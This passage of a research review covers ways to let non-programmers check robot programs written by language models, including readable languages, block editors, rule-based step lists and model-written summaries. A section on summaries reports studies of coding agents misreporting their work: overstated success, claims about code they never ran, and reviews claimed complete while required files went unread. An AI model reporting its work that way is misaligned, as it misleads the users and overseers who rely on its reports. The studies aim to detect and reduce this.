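Some developers try to make the program itself readable, so that it needs little or no translation. Standard Bots, which makes robot arms, advertises "routines that read like stories" in *The world's most accessible robots*. It offers a drag-and-drop block editor and an AI agent that can write, edit and debug the routines. These are the company's own claims, and it gives no test of whether operators understand what they read. A routine that is easy to read can still omit details such as the grip force. Customers can also control the arm through code alongside the visual editor, so a reviewer should ask whether any such code is in use.

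Another way is to restrict what a program can express. *An LLM-powered Natural-to-Robotic Language Translation Framework with Correctness Guarantees* (Chen, Nie and colleagues, 2025) describes the Robot Skill Language, which has twelve commands, such as `FORWARD`, `APPROACH` and `GRASP`. A language model writes the program, and software called a compiler checks it and translates it into the programming language Python. If the compiler finds a mistake, the model receives the error message and tries again.

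The "guarantees" in the title cover less than a lay reviewer might assume. The compiler checks that the program follows the rules of the language, which include a ban on negative numbers so that "forward" can never mean backward. It does not check that the program does the right thing. `GRASP` takes an object's name but not a force, so feature D, the 140-newton default, would be as invisible as it is in Python. The language has no loops or conditions yet, so it could not express the bottle program. Much of its readability comes from such limits.

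*Declarative Reactive Robot Behaviors from Imperative Language Models* (Berenz, Kim and Schölkopf, 2026) uses a more capable language called Playful. It is declarative, meaning that a script states which actions belong to which conditions rather than giving a sequence of steps. The robot evaluates all the statements continuously. If two actions need the same part of the robot, the one with the higher priority runs. Feature B, the area check that runs only once, would be harder to write by accident in such a language, because the robot would keep checking any condition attached to the loading. A lay reader would need to learn that, unlike in ordinary instructions, the order of the lines doesn't matter.

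A Playful program also has Python code for the detailed sensing and movement. Berenz and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 to program a humanoid robot to greet visitors and to guard a location. Given only the manuals, the model put 40 elements of the logic in the readable script and 41 in Python. The researchers then added a page of guidelines, which required the script to describe the behaviour fully and safety constraints to be visible there, not hidden in Python. With the guidelines, the model put 76 elements in the script and 19 in Python.

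This is the most useful result here for anyone who commissions such a system, because it suggests that a readable language achieves little by itself and that a short written rule can help a lot. However, it comes from two behaviours on one robot. A fifth of the logic was still in Python, and because the researchers counted all logical elements together, the count does not show whether any of that fifth affected safety. They have not tested the scripts on users, and they expect an expert to do the auditing.

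### The bottle program as blocks

Suppose an editor draws the bottle program by fixed rules, with one block for each instruction. Each block shows its action and object but hides its settings until the reviewer clicks. Indentation shows that one block wraps around others.

```
TRY: check whether the area is clear
IF THE CHECK FAILS WITH AN ERROR: treat the area as clear
WHEN the area is clear, DO
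    REPEAT until the tray is full
        FIND a bottle
        MOVE ABOVE the bottle
        REPEAT until GRIP the bottle succeeds
            MOVE ABOVE the bottle
        MOVE TO the tray
        RELEASE
```

| Feature | Does it show? | What the reviewer has to notice |
|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | A failed check leads to the same answer as a successful one |
| B | Yes | The area check is above the outer "repeat" block, not inside it |
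| C | Yes | The inner "repeat" block has no limit on attempts |
| D | Never | The "grip" block has no force setting, because the code gives none |
| E | Only when opened | One "move" block contains 0.25 metres per second and another contains 1.0 |
| F | Never | There is no block for the case where the robot finds no bottle |

This improves on the one-sentence summary, which omitted all six. But only A is stated in words. The reviewer has to infer B from the position of a block and C from the absence of a number.

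A block editor with no block for errors would show a grey block at the top, so the reviewer would at least know that something about the area check was missing. A flowchart drawn by a model might merge the first two lines into a single box called "Check area", and the reviewer would have no way to tell from the chart that A had been left out.

An editor's designers could do better with little effort. They could print speeds on the face of every "move" block, which would make E visible. They could have the software look up library defaults, so that the "grip" block read "140 newtons, library default". For F, they could give every "find" block a second exit for failure and leave it visibly empty when the code doesn't handle failure, so that the diagram showed where the step was missing.

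### Whether people read blocks better than text

Most of the research on this question comes from schools. *Visual and Textual Programming Languages* (2017), a review, describes an experiment by Price and Barnes in which half of the middle school students worked with blocks and half with text. The block group performed better and finished slightly more confident. In *Transitioning from introductory block-based and text-based environments to professional programming languages* (2019), high school students who learned with blocks also did better than classmates who used an equivalent text tool. The difference disappeared after both groups spent ten weeks learning Java, an ordinary text language.

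A student quoted in Weintrop (2021) said, "Java is not in English it's in Java language, the blocks are in English". If that is the main reason blocks help, much of the benefit comes from the words rather than the shapes, and a list of steps in plain language might work nearly as well.

These students were learning to write programs, whereas a lay reviewer has to judge a finished one. Weintrop, Killen and colleagues (2019), in *Block-based Comprehension*, studied a situation closer to the reviewer's, a United States exam in which students had to read short programs in blocks and in text without being able to run them. The existence of such an exam suggests that reading blocks is a skill that people can lack. Grover and Basu (2017), in *Measuring Student Learning in Introductory Block-Based Programming*, examined misconceptions about loops, variables and true-or-false logic among learners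 who used blocks. A reviewer who is unsure which steps a "repeat" block repeats will miss B.

Blocks are also unlikely to stop reviewers from reading a program's purpose into its code, as Zi and colleagues found their students did. A reviewer who reads "repeat until grip succeeds" can easily picture the grip succeeding. Nobody appears to have tested how many machine operators or carers can find a fault planted in a robot program drawn as blocks.

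## Producing a step list from the code by fixed rules

A sentence can state directly a feature that reviewers often have to infer from a diagram, either from where a block sits or from what is missing. Software can write such sentences from the code using fixed translation rules, which give the same result every time. The resulting step list is a rule-based summary. Because no language model is used, an intent error can get in only through the rules or through names and comments in the code.

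Researchers have studied this method most closely for database queries, which are short programs that look up information. Like lay reviewers, the people who use these queries cannot read the code that a model writes from their requests.

### How STEPS explains a query

Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Interactive Text-to-SQL Generation via Editable Step-by-Step Explanations*, built a system called STEPS for queries in SQL, the usual database language. This query asks for the names of all students over 18:

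```sql
SELECT name FROM student WHERE age > 18
```

STEPS first parses the query into a syntax tree, the nested structure that a computer builds when it reads code. This tree has one branch for each of the three parts that begin with a word in capitals. STEPS then translates every word and symbol on a branch by rule. `SELECT` becomes "Return", `WHERE` becomes "Keep the records where", and `>` becomes "is greater than". Finally it puts the sentences in the order in which the database does the work, which differs from the order in the code:

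1. In table student.
2. Keep the records where the age is greater than 18.
3. Return the name.

STEPS uses 32 rules for single elements and four more for queries that contain other queries. An earlier system used 57 hand-written templates for complete explanations and could not handle a query that fitted none of them. Because STEPS translates the smallest parts of a query and joins the results, it can describe combinations its designers never saw. A tool that describes robot programs written by a language model needs the same flexibility, since nobody knows in advance how the model will nest its loops and conditions.

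Users of STEPS can correct a wrong step by rewriting its sentence, and the system then changes the query. In the first of two evaluations by Tian and colleagues, a script simulated the user by comparing each query with the correct answer and correcting every error. The share of correct queries rose from 57.6% to 97.9%. Tian and colleagues note that this is an upper bound, because a real reader could miss some errors.

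The second evaluation had 24 participants, of whom ten had never used SQL and ten knew only the basics. They had ten minutes with each of three tools to complete eight tasks. On average, they got 5.7 tasks right with STEPS, compared with 3.5 with DIY, which offers corrections in drop-down menus, and 1.7 with MISP, which has users answer yes-or-no questions. Tian and colleagues describe this as almost twice and four times as many, which overstates the actual ratios of about 1.6 and 3.4. People who had never used SQL did about as well as the others.

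For a lay reviewer, the more important result is that 86% of the tasks people finished with STEPS were correct. In the other 14%, they accepted a wrong query despite having a step-by-step description of it. They could also see the query's answer, whereas someone approving a robot program has to decide before the real robot runs it. The queries in the study could only read data, so a wrong one would give a wrong answer but do no damage.

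### What SQLucid added

*SQLucid* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2024) keeps STEPS's translation rules but links the list of steps to the data. Three people who tried STEPS in a pilot study had trouble finding the columns that the sentences mentioned and understanding how the system combined tables. In SQLucid, pointing at a column's name in a sentence highlights that column in the database, and clicking on a step shows the resulting data.

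In a study with 30 people, 85% of the tasks finished with SQLucid were correct, compared with 67% for DIY and 56% for MISP. A smaller study with eight people compared versions of SQLucid. With the plain text list, they finished 4.9 of eight tasks on average and got 81.6% of those right. With both additions, they finished 6.4 and got 84.3% right. The difference in accuracy is too small to mean much with only eight people, but the figures suggest that the additions mostly saved time. The additions may also have made people overconfident. In the larger study, users rated their confidence in the final query at 6.42 out of 7 on average, although about one in seven finished queries was wrong.

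For a robot program, a simulation that pauses after each step would be the equivalent of showing the data after each step. It would help reviewers understand a sentence such as "Move to the stored position", which means little to anyone who doesn't know where that position is.

### Turning code back into a request

Liu, Sarkar and colleagues (2023) used similar rules for a different purpose in *What It Wants Me To Say*. Their system lets people analyse a spreadsheet by typing a request, which a language model turns into hidden Python code. To help users learn which requests work, the system translates the code back into a request that should produce the same code. They call this method grounded abstraction matching.

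In one example, a journalist has a spreadsheet of astronauts and asks for each astronaut's average mission length. The system returns a new column and two steps. The first step creates the column, and the second divides each astronaut's hours in space by the number of times "STS" appears in their list of missions.

The second step shows that the code fails for astronauts who flew on spacecraft other than the Space Shuttle, because the letters "STS" appear only in the names of Shuttle flights.

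Liu and colleagues distinguish their step list from an explanation of the code, although several of the 12 people who tested the method used it as one. An explanation can take whatever form is clearest, such as a picture or a much longer text, but the sentences in the step list also have to work as commands. When these two aims conflicted, they compromised. For example, the word "string" guides the model well but means nothing to most people, so they used "text" after checking that the model still understood it.

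If the sentence "load the tray with bottles" always made a model write the bottle program, it would perfectly meet the standard of grounded abstraction matching but omit all six safety-relevant features. A summary for approval has to describe what the code does. The matching was also imperfect. When Liu and colleagues fed the sentences back to the model, the new code gave the same output about 85% of the time.

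Liu and colleagues' work also shows why translating Python symbol by symbol is not enough. The same square brackets can pick out a column of a table or the first letter of a word, depending on what comes before them, so the software has to work out what kind of thing each value is before it can choose a sentence. Python also counts from zero, so the item it numbers 1 is the second one. Their software added one before showing such a number. The step list for a robot program that puts a bottle in slot 0 needs the same correction, or the operator will look for the bottle in the wrong place. The rules could not produce any steps for 13 of 159 queries.

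### Rules for the bottle program

A small set of rules covers the whole bottle program. In this table, capital letters stand for whatever the code contains at that point.

| Code | Sentence |
|---|---|
| `move_above(X, H, speed=S)` | Move to H above the top of X, at S |
| `move_to(P, speed=S)` | Move to the stored position P, at S |
| `find(X)` | Find X |
| `grip(X)` | Close the gripper on X |
| `release()` | Open the gripper |
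| `while not T:` | Repeat until T |
| `if T:` | If T, do the following |
| `try: A` with `except E: B` | Do A. If E happens, do B |

The code contains only the number 0.10, so the units and the words "above the top of" come from a description of the library, which engineers write once. The description must also record which functions are checks and which move the robot. For example, the line `while not grip(part):` looks like a test, but the gripper closes every time the robot runs it. Python mostly runs from top to bottom, so robot code needs less reordering than SQL does, but here the software has to list the grip step before the instruction to repeat it.

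Translated literally, the line `clear = True` would become "set clear to yes", which few operators would understand. The software should instead trace the name back to `area_clear()` and print "treat the area as clear". The wording is then the same whether the model named the variable `clear`, `ok` or `x`.

With these rules alone, the list would show A and both speeds for E. It would omit D and F, and the reader would have to work out B and C from the layout, as with the blocks. Four more rules make the software search for what is missing from the code.

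| Feature | What the software looks for | What it adds to the list |
|---|---|---|
| D | A setting that the code does not give | The library's value, marked as a default |
| C | A repeat with no maximum count or time | "There is no limit" |
| B | A check that decides whether a repeat may start but does not run again inside it | "The robot does not repeat this check" |
| F | A possible result for which the code has no step | "There is no step for" that result |

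One last rule prints the highest speed and where it occurs. Together the rules produce this list:

```
1. Check whether the area is clear.
   - If the area sensor reports an error, treat the area as clear.
   - The robot does not repeat this check during steps 3 to 8.
2. If the area is clear, go on to step 3. If it is not, end the program.
3. Repeat steps 4 to 8 until the tray is full. There is no limit on repeats.
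4. Find a bottle.
   - There is no step for the case where the robot finds no bottle.
5. Move to 10 centimetres above the top of the bottle, at 0.25 metres per second.
6. Close the gripper on the bottle with a force of 140 newtons (library default).
   - If the grip fails, do step 5 again and retry. There is no limit on attempts.
7. Move to the stored position "tray", at 1.0 metre per second.
8. Open the gripper.
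Highest speed: 1.0 metre per second, at step 7.
All other movements: 0.25 metres per second.
```

All six features now appear in words or numbers. The rules also produce an extra line, which shows that step 3 has no limit either. If the sensor that detects a full tray sticks, the robot will keep bringing bottles to the tray. A programmer looking for six known faults could easily have missed this one.

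The drawback is that fixed rules do not rank facts by importance. The sentence in step 2 about the program ending if the area is not clear describes something harmless, but it has the same weight as the sentence about the failed sensor. The list has no warnings about danger, so an operator who reads "treat the area as clear" still has to realise that somebody could be standing there.

### Whether such a list is accurate by construction

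Tian and colleagues write that their rule-based algorithm "guarantees a deterministic and accurate translation". Fixed rules do make the translation deterministic, but it is accurate only if every rule is right, and the people who write the rules can make mistakes.

Tian and colleagues' tables contain a small error. To train the part of STEPS that reads users' corrections, they listed phrases that could replace "greater than", including "no less than". The two differ because seven is no less than seven but isn't greater than seven. The error doesn't affect the explanations that users read, though it shows how easily a mistake can get into a table that careful people have checked. A correct rule can also mislead. SQL's `BETWEEN` includes both end values, while many readers will assume that the translation "is between" excludes them. However, a faulty rule is wrong in the same way every time,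 so a programmer who finds the fault can correct it for all later programs.

The library descriptions are a weaker point, because the list depends on them for everything that the code does not contain. If engineers change the default grip force to 200 newtons and forget to update the description, step 6 will still give 140. The software should read such values from the installed library wherever it can. The rule for F covers less than its wording suggests, because it applies only to results that a function can report. The list will mention the missing step if `find` can report "nothing found", but it will not mention a dropped bottle if `move_to` cannot report that the bottle slipped out on the way to the tray.

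Values that the robot calculates during the run are a different problem. If the carrying speed were `distance("tray") / 2`, the rule could print only the formula, and the reviewer would have to work out that the speed is 0.5 metres per second for a tray one metre away and 1.5 for a tray three metres away. The software could print a range of speeds if the library recorded how far away the tray can be. Otherwise it should state that the speed has no fixed value, which at least gives the reviewer a reason to ask a programmer.

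A step list would show *Alchemist*'s `pour` command as a single line, leaving out the code inside the function. That may be acceptable when engineers have written and tested the function, but often the model has written it. *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (2026) includes instructions that require a robot-programming agent to put every meaningful sub-operation into its own named function and forbid flat lists of low-level commands. This is good advice for code that programmers will read, but a step list made from the top level of such a program would consist of names that the model chose, and a function called `gentle_grip` can close the gripper with any force. The rules should therefore expand every function that the model wrote into its steps and leave only calls to the tested library as single lines.

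Comments, the notes in code that the computer ignores, are worse than names because they usually record what the writer intended. *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (2026), which concerns programs that operate a desktop computer, uses a fixed rule to describe each action to an automatic checker. The rule uses the comment next to the action if there is one. If there is neither a comment nor a description of the surrounding function, it restates the command literally, for example as "run a shell command on the VM". The checker also receives the code, so it can compare the two, but a reviewer who does not code could not. A comment reading "stop if the sensor fails" beside `clear = True` would put the wrong sentence in the list. A literal restatement avoids that mistake but gives the reviewer almost no information, since a shell command can list some files or delete them all.

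Numbered steps also suggest that one action ends before the next begins, but many robot libraries have commands that start a movement and let the program continue before it finishes. If step 3 starts a conveyor belt and step 4 picks up a bottle, the belt is still running during step 4, and an operator who reaches for a fallen bottle may not expect the belt to be moving. Each such command needs a rule for listing the steps during which the movement continues. If a program controls two arms whose timing depends on their sensors, it may be impossible to know in advance which steps overlap, and a list is probably the wrong format.

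### Long programs and headings

The list for the bottle program uses about 150 words for 13 lines of code. At that rate, a 300-line program would need about 3,500 words, most of them about harmless movements. Tian and colleagues cite a laboratory study of 112 computer science students who easily got lost in long, complex queries. They also cite a comparison of three query tools in which most people preferred the shorter explanations produced by DIY. An operator with an idle machine is unlikely to have more patience for a long list.

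One remedy is to group the steps under headings, which for the bottle program might be "Check the area", "Pick up a bottle" and "Put it in the tray". But someone who reads only the headings learns no more than they would from the one-sentence summary at the beginning, and sees none of the six features. If the headings come from function names, the model wrote them too.

Merging similar steps also hides information, though less obviously. *PlanVerb* (Canal, Krivić and colleagues, 2022) describes software that puts a robot's plan into sentences at several levels of detail. It can merge three separate grasps into "grasp A, B and C", or several short journeys into one long one. In one example, a robot called Tomo travels from a kitchen shelf to a counter "via coffee table". At the most abstract level, the software drops such intermediate points, so the reader isn't told that the robot passes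 the coffee table, which matters if someone is sitting there.

PlanVerb also partly solves this problem. The person who describes an action for the software can mark part of its sentence as required, and shorter versions must keep that part. Engineers could mark speed and force in a robot library the same way. Wording from the four rules for missing things should also be required, so that a folded heading reads "Pick up a bottle: no step if none found, 140 newtons by default, no limit on attempts". Identical movements can then share a line without hiding a warning.

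The order of the steps affects how quickly people understand a plan. In *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (2025), people read a warehouse robot's plan one action at a time and tried to guess its goal. The plans averaged about nine actions, roughly the length of the bottle list. When the software showed the most informative actions first, people needed far fewer actions to guess the goal than when they read the plan from beginning to end. But reviewers usually know the goal already, which tempts them to read it into the steps. Execution order is therefore better for checking a plan, even though it takes longer to understand.

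### What researchers have tried with robots

Translating robot behaviour by fixed rules is an established technique when the output is for other software. *BehaVerify* (Serbinowska, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) applies it to behaviour trees, which are branching diagrams that determine what a robot does next. The software converts a tree into working Python or Haskell code and into a mathematical model that another program can use to check whether the robot could ever break a stated requirement, but it does not produce prose.

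Other researchers have produced prose, mainly to answer questions. *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* (2026) describes an earlier method that rearranges a behaviour tree into a goal, subgoals, steps and single actions, then fills in a template suited to the question. Hayes and Shah (2017) came closer to describing programs in *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*. Their system describes how robot controllers behave, including controllers that use ordinary if-then logic. They intended it to help non-experts diagnose faults and demonstrated it on several kinds of controller. No published study seems to have given lay readers a rule-based list made from a robot program or behaviour tree and measured whether they found a fault in it.

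PlanVerb comes nearest to this approach, but it describes plans, which are sequences of actions that planning software has already chosen, so it doesn't have to handle loops or error branches. It also picks at random among synonyms such as "go", "travel" and "move". This makes the text livelier, but a reviewer comparing two versions could mistake a new word for a new movement.

Canal and colleagues gave 42 people two descriptions of a plan for two office robots and asked them why certain actions were in it. Of these people, 57% knew nothing about task planning. One description was a plain list of steps, and the other was shorter and gave reasons, such as that going to the office entrance would let the robot Tomo pick up the post. About half of the people answered correctly with the plain list, and more than 80% with the version that gave reasons.

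The questions were about reasons, so a description that included reasons was bound to do better, and none of the questions required finding a mistake. But an operator who doesn't know why a step is there can hardly judge whether it should be. The list for the bottle program gives no reasons, and adding more rules would not change that. PlanVerb can give reasons because planning software records which actions make others possible. Python code contains no such record, so the reasons have to come from a person or a language model.

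## Having a language model write the summary

A language model can supply reasons for a program's steps, which fixed rules cannot. For the bottle program, it might explain that the robot approaches slowly to avoid knocking the bottle over. This reason is a guess, since the code doesn't record one, but it would help an operator follow the program. A model can also describe code that no rule covers, and it can put the failed sensor first and leave harmless details for later.

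When a language model writes the summary freely from the code, nothing ties each sentence to the lines it describes. The summary can leave out the 140-newton grip (an omission) or wrongly state that the robot stops when the sensor fails (an intent error). How often these errors occur probably depends on whether the model sees the user's request as well as the code, whether it also wrote the code, and whether it writes freely or fills in a form.

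### Whether the model should see the request

Suppose an operator typed, "Load the tray with bottles, but only while nobody is near the robot." A model that has both this request and the thirteen-line program can base each sentence of its summary on either one. For most of the program, the choice makes no difference. But the program checks the area only once (B) and ignores a failed sensor (A), so a model that copies from the request could write "The robot loads bottles only while nobody is near", which is false. The operator would approve that sentence because it matches what they typed.

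The students in Zi and colleagues' study made this mistake when they predicted the code's output from its description. Researchers could measure it in language models by having a model summarise the same faulty programs with and without the request. Nobody appears to have published that comparison, so the argument rests on related experiments.

Misleading text affects how models read code. *CodeCrash* (Lam, Huang and colleagues, 2025) asked 17 language models what short programs would output. Adding comments that contradicted the code lowered accuracy by about 13 percentage points on average, and adding contradictory messages for the program to print had almost the same effect. A request resembles a false comment only where the code fails to carry it out, but a reviewer needs to know about those places. Most of the models in *CodeCrash* date from 2024, and the larger and newer ones were misled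 less, but the problem remains. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026), all eight models tested changed some of their verdicts on whether code was secure when only the text around the code changed.

A request can also make a model too critical. According to *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), models that compare code with a requirement often misclassify correct code as failing to meet it.

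A model that hasn't seen the request can't point out that the program does something the operator never asked for. *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025) offers a partial remedy, a prompt that has the model summarise the requirement and the code separately before comparing them. Using two sessions would keep the request and the code further apart. A model would write the summary from the code alone in the first session, and a model in the second would compare the finished summary with the request and list the differences.

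Even without the request, the names in the code give hints about its purpose. Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, replaced the names in Python programs with uninformative ones without changing the programs' behaviour. GPT-4o recognised one program as the game Minesweeper when it had the original names, but without them it described changes to a grid line by line and never mentioned a game. Across one set of programs, the average score for its summaries fell from 87.3 to 58.7 out of 100.

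That score depends partly on whether a description states the program's purpose, so the fall does not show that the descriptions became less accurate. A literal account of each line might even suit someone who has to approve a robot program. Software could delete the comments and replace every name the code-writing model chose with a neutral one, leaving only the library's own names. In the bottle program, `clear` would become something like `value_1`, so the name would no longer suggest to the summarising model that the area check had succeeded. This suggestion would need testing on robot programs.

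### Whether the model that wrote the code should describe it

The easiest way to get a summary is to ask the model for one as soon as it has finished the code. Cocobo uses GPT-4 to write both the code and the summary, and Alchemist shows users an explanation from the model that wrote the program. But when the model is asked for the summary, the conversation also contains the request, the model's plan and perhaps several failed attempts, and the model may describe any of these instead of the final code.

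In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 agent-written reports on ordinary software work against the records of that work. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of the reports (37%). They also studied 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after users challenged them. Of these, 69% overstated how well the work had succeeded.

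In one case, a user reported that a program could not find the tables in its database. The agent added code and wrote that the code made sure the tables existed. When the user restarted the program, the same errors came back. The new code was discarding every command that would have created a table, because each one began with a comment. The agent had described what its code was for, which is an intent error, and the user found out only by running the program. Finding such an error by running a robot's program could injure someone.

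Other researchers report far fewer faults. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 23,247 descriptions that agents had written for their own proposed changes to shared code. They found a clear mismatch in only 1.7%, ranging from 0.4% for the agent Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. The figure is low partly because their formula, which compares such things as the length of a description and the types of file it mentions, missed almost half of the mismatches in a check against human judgements. It would be very unlikely to detect that `clear = True` was the wrong response to a sensor error. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) finds that agents' descriptions generally fit their changes, but it uses measures of textual similarity, which would also be very unlikely to detect such an error.

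The kinds of mismatch are more informative than the rate. Gong and colleagues sorted 432 partly or wholly mismatched descriptions by hand. The most common fault was describing a change that the agent had not made (45%), followed by understating how much had changed (22%).

Newer models still make such mistakes. In *AgentSWE* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its finished program produced the required output in both test cases, but it had never run the final version. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents that had to review a set of files. In 68% of runs, they left at least one required file entirely unread, and most of their reports on those runs either claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap. A model could similarly write a confident summary of a robot program after opening only some of its files.

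These studies concern reports of work, which include claims about tests and progress, so their error rates do not apply to a description of thirteen lines of code. But they are a good reason to start a new session for the summary and supply only the final program and the library's documentation. It is less clear whether a different model would do better than the same model in a new session. A different model would be less likely to repeat the first model's misreading, but both may expect the same familiar patterns.

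### Changing the code to see whether the summary changes

In *Using Mutation-Analysis to Examine an LLM's Ability to Summarize Code* (2026), Khatib, Vasilescu and colleagues measured how closely model-written summaries follow the code. They had a model summarise a program, made a small deliberate change to the program's behaviour (a mutation), and had the model summarise the new version in a fresh session. The prompt was always "Explain the following code snippet in plain English", with no hint that anything had changed.

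People then compared the two summaries and counted the change as shown if they could identify it. For example, a program that sorts a list first checks whether the list has more than one item, and the researchers changed the one to a two. GPT-4's new summary gave the number as two, so the change counted as shown.

They made three kinds of change. Value changes altered a number or another setting. Decision changes altered a comparison or calculation, such as replacing "greater than" with "less than". Statement changes removed, repeated or moved a line.

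The first experiment used 27 changes to each of 12 Python programs that the researchers had produced with GPT-4 and edited by hand. Two people separately judged all 324 results and agreed on 96.6% of them. GPT-4 did much worse as the programs became more complicated. In the table, a class is a bundle of data with the functions that work on it, and a multi-threaded program does several things at once.

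| Type of program | Changes shown in GPT-4's summaries |
|---|---|
| Single function | 76.5% |
| One class | 33.3% |
| Several classes | 28.4% |
| Several classes, multi-threaded | 17.3% |

Program length mattered too. The median program was 60 lines long where the summary showed the change and 116 lines where it did not. The position of the change, whether near the beginning, middle or end of the program, made no clear difference.

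These results are out of date because they come from a 2023 version of GPT-4. The second experiment included a newer model, GPT-5.2, and used 50 short human-written programs, with one change of each kind made to every program.

| Kind of change | GPT-4 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 58% | 92% |
| Decision | 44% | 88% |
| Statement | 46% | 76% |
| All 150 changes | 49.3% | 85.3% |

Only one person judged these results, but that person applied the same criteria to both models, and the improvement is too large to be a matter of taste. Khatib and colleagues call this a best case for GPT-5.2, because nearly all the programs were single functions. They did not test it on the complicated programs that GPT-4 had failed on. They also tried Gemini 2.5 Flash on a handful of programs and saw the same kinds of failure. They did not test later models, which probably miss fewer changes.

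### How the summaries failed

Some summaries were too general to show the change. In one program, a function was supposed to find the item at the head of a group and return it to the rest of the program. The researchers removed the return step, which would have caused an error. GPT-4 described both versions as finding the head of the group. Neither description was exactly false, but both left out what the function returned.

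In the other failures, GPT-4 described the original behaviour even though the code now did something else. One program stored items in a hash map, a structure for looking things up quickly. A hash map normally divides the number of items by the number of places to get its load factor, and makes more room when the result exceeds 0.7. The researchers changed the division to multiplication. With 10 items and 16 places, the load factor should be about 0.63, but the changed program would get 160 and make more room unnecessarily. GPT-4 still described the load factor as "size divided by capacity". Almost every hash map calculates it that way, and GPT-4 seems to have described the usual calculation.

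A misleading label caused another intent error. A shop program printed each customer's name and the money in their wallet. The researchers changed it to print the contents of the customer's shopping cart but left the label "Wallet: " in place. GPT-4 wrote that the program printed wallet balances.

The bottle program could cause both of these errors. A model writing prose, like one drawing a flowchart, could assume that a failed check stops the robot and so miss `clear = True`. The name `area_clear` could also mislead it, as the wallet label did, by suggesting that the area is clear whenever the robot starts.

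In more than 48% of the cases where GPT-5.2 showed a change, it also called the change a mistake, with words such as "bug" or "will crash". This behaviour was new and would help a lay reviewer. Khatib and colleagues suspect that the model was recognising departures from well-known algorithms. A robot program for one particular tray has no well-known version, and a speed of 1.0 metre per second is not as obviously wrong as a broken sorting method. A model could therefore report the speed correctly without warning the reviewer about it.

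### What the results mean for a robot program

The bottle program resembles the short functions on which GPT-5.2 did well. A program that coordinates two arms and a conveyor belt is closer to the multi-threaded programs, for which the study has no GPT-5.2 result. Feature F, the missing step for when the robot finds no bottle, is most like a removed statement, and GPT-5.2 did worst on statement changes. Feature D, the default grip force, has no equivalent in the study, and a model cannot report it without the library's documentation.

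Unlike a lay reviewer, the judges also had two summaries to compare and knew that something had changed. With the sorting program, they could see that "greater than 1" had become "greater than 2". Someone who read only the second summary would have no reason to think that 2 was wrong. The 85.3% therefore measures how often the summary contains the information, and a reviewer who sees only one summary will notice the fault less often.

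A summary also has to include every safety-relevant feature. Suppose each of the bottle program's six features has an 85.3% chance of appearing in the summary, independently of the others. The chance that all six appear is 0.853 to the sixth power, or about 39%. The average summary would contain 5.1 of the six and would probably look thorough. For a 95% chance of a complete summary, each feature would need to appear about 99.1% of the time.

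The features are probably not independent. If a model summarizes one program poorly, it may omit several features at once, leaving more of the other summaries complete. The chance of a complete summary could then be well above 39%, though it could not exceed 85.3% if each feature appeared at that rate.

### What people without programming experience ask for

A complete summary is of little use to a reviewer who can't follow it. *INTELLIEXPLAIN* (Yan, LaToza and Yao, 2024) tested a chatbot based on GPT-3.5 with ten people who had little or no programming experience, using ten SQL tasks and ten Python tasks. The researchers picked tasks on which the model's first code was wrong, so the participants had to find the mistake and ask for a correction.

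Participants asked for an explanation of the whole code in about 87% of conversations, but half of them later complained that the explanations were too long and complicated. They asked what technical terms meant in 38% of the SQL conversations and 22% of the Python ones. In roughly a third of conversations, they asked the chatbot to work through a run of the code. A robot simulation would meet that request better than a description.

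Yan and colleagues then built IntelliExplain, which uses shorter explanations. For SQL, it turns the query back into a question for the user to compare with their own. One user asked how many different left-handed winners had played in the WTA Championships, a tennis tournament. The restated question included only those whose opponents were not left-handed, which revealed a condition the user had not requested. For Python, IntelliExplain describes the program's purpose and main steps in a short paragraph.

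Ten other people used this system on the same tasks.

| Tasks solved | Ordinary chatbot | IntelliExplain |
|---|---|---|
| SQL | 10.3% | 21.9% |
| Python | 26.4% | 51.8% |

The success rate roughly doubled, but people still failed on most SQL tasks and almost half of the Python ones. The explanations may not account for all of the improvement, because IntelliExplain also showed users the result of running the code and guided them through giving feedback. In interviews, participants said they relied on the explanations to correct errors.

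The researchers checked the first explanation from 20 conversations, and every one matched the code. However, the mistake was visible in only five of the ten SQL explanations and seven of the ten Python ones, because the others omitted the details that would have shown it. A larger check gave similar results.

The SQL results also bear on whether to show the model the user's request. IntelliExplain's prompt included the user's question and an instruction to write in a similar style, which seems to invite the model to repeat the question. Yet in the larger check, only one of 30 restated questions contradicted the query, so seeing the request evidently does not always cause false statements, at least with short queries. It may still have encouraged the model to leave out differences between the question and the query, but Yan and colleagues did not test a prompt without the question.

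The ordinary chatbot also sometimes invented a final result that matched the expected one when participants asked it to work through a run. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues, 2025) reports the same behaviour in public chats from 2023 and 2024 with a chatbot that could not run code. One user gave it eleven numbers and asked which ones added up to 389. The chatbot wrote a program and then displayed its supposed output, two sets of numbers with the right total. The first set included a 6 and the second a 14, neither of which was on the user's list.

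In 84 of the chats, users asked the chatbot to run code or give the output of a run. The chatbot plainly stated that it lacked some ability in only 36% of these chats. Many current assistants can run code, so invented output should be less common now, but the GPT-5.6 Sol report shows that a model can still vouch for a file it never ran. A summary for a lay reviewer should include a sentence such as "the program passed its tests" only if ordinary software has copied the result from the record of a real run.

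### Replacing a free prompt with a form

The wording of a prompt strongly affects what a model leaves out. Oli, Banjade and colleagues (2023), in *The Behavior of Large Language Models When Prompted to Generate Code Explanations*, tried 14 prompts on three early models and rated a sample of 200 explanations. They judged 92% of the answers to "Can you explain this code?" complete, but only 43% of the answers to "Can you summarize this code?" Adding "for a learner" to the second prompt raised the second figure to 86%. The sample had only about 14 explanations per prompt, and the models are long out of date. *Prompt-Driven Code Summarization* (2026), a review of more recent research, still warns that small differences in wording can substantially alter a model's output.

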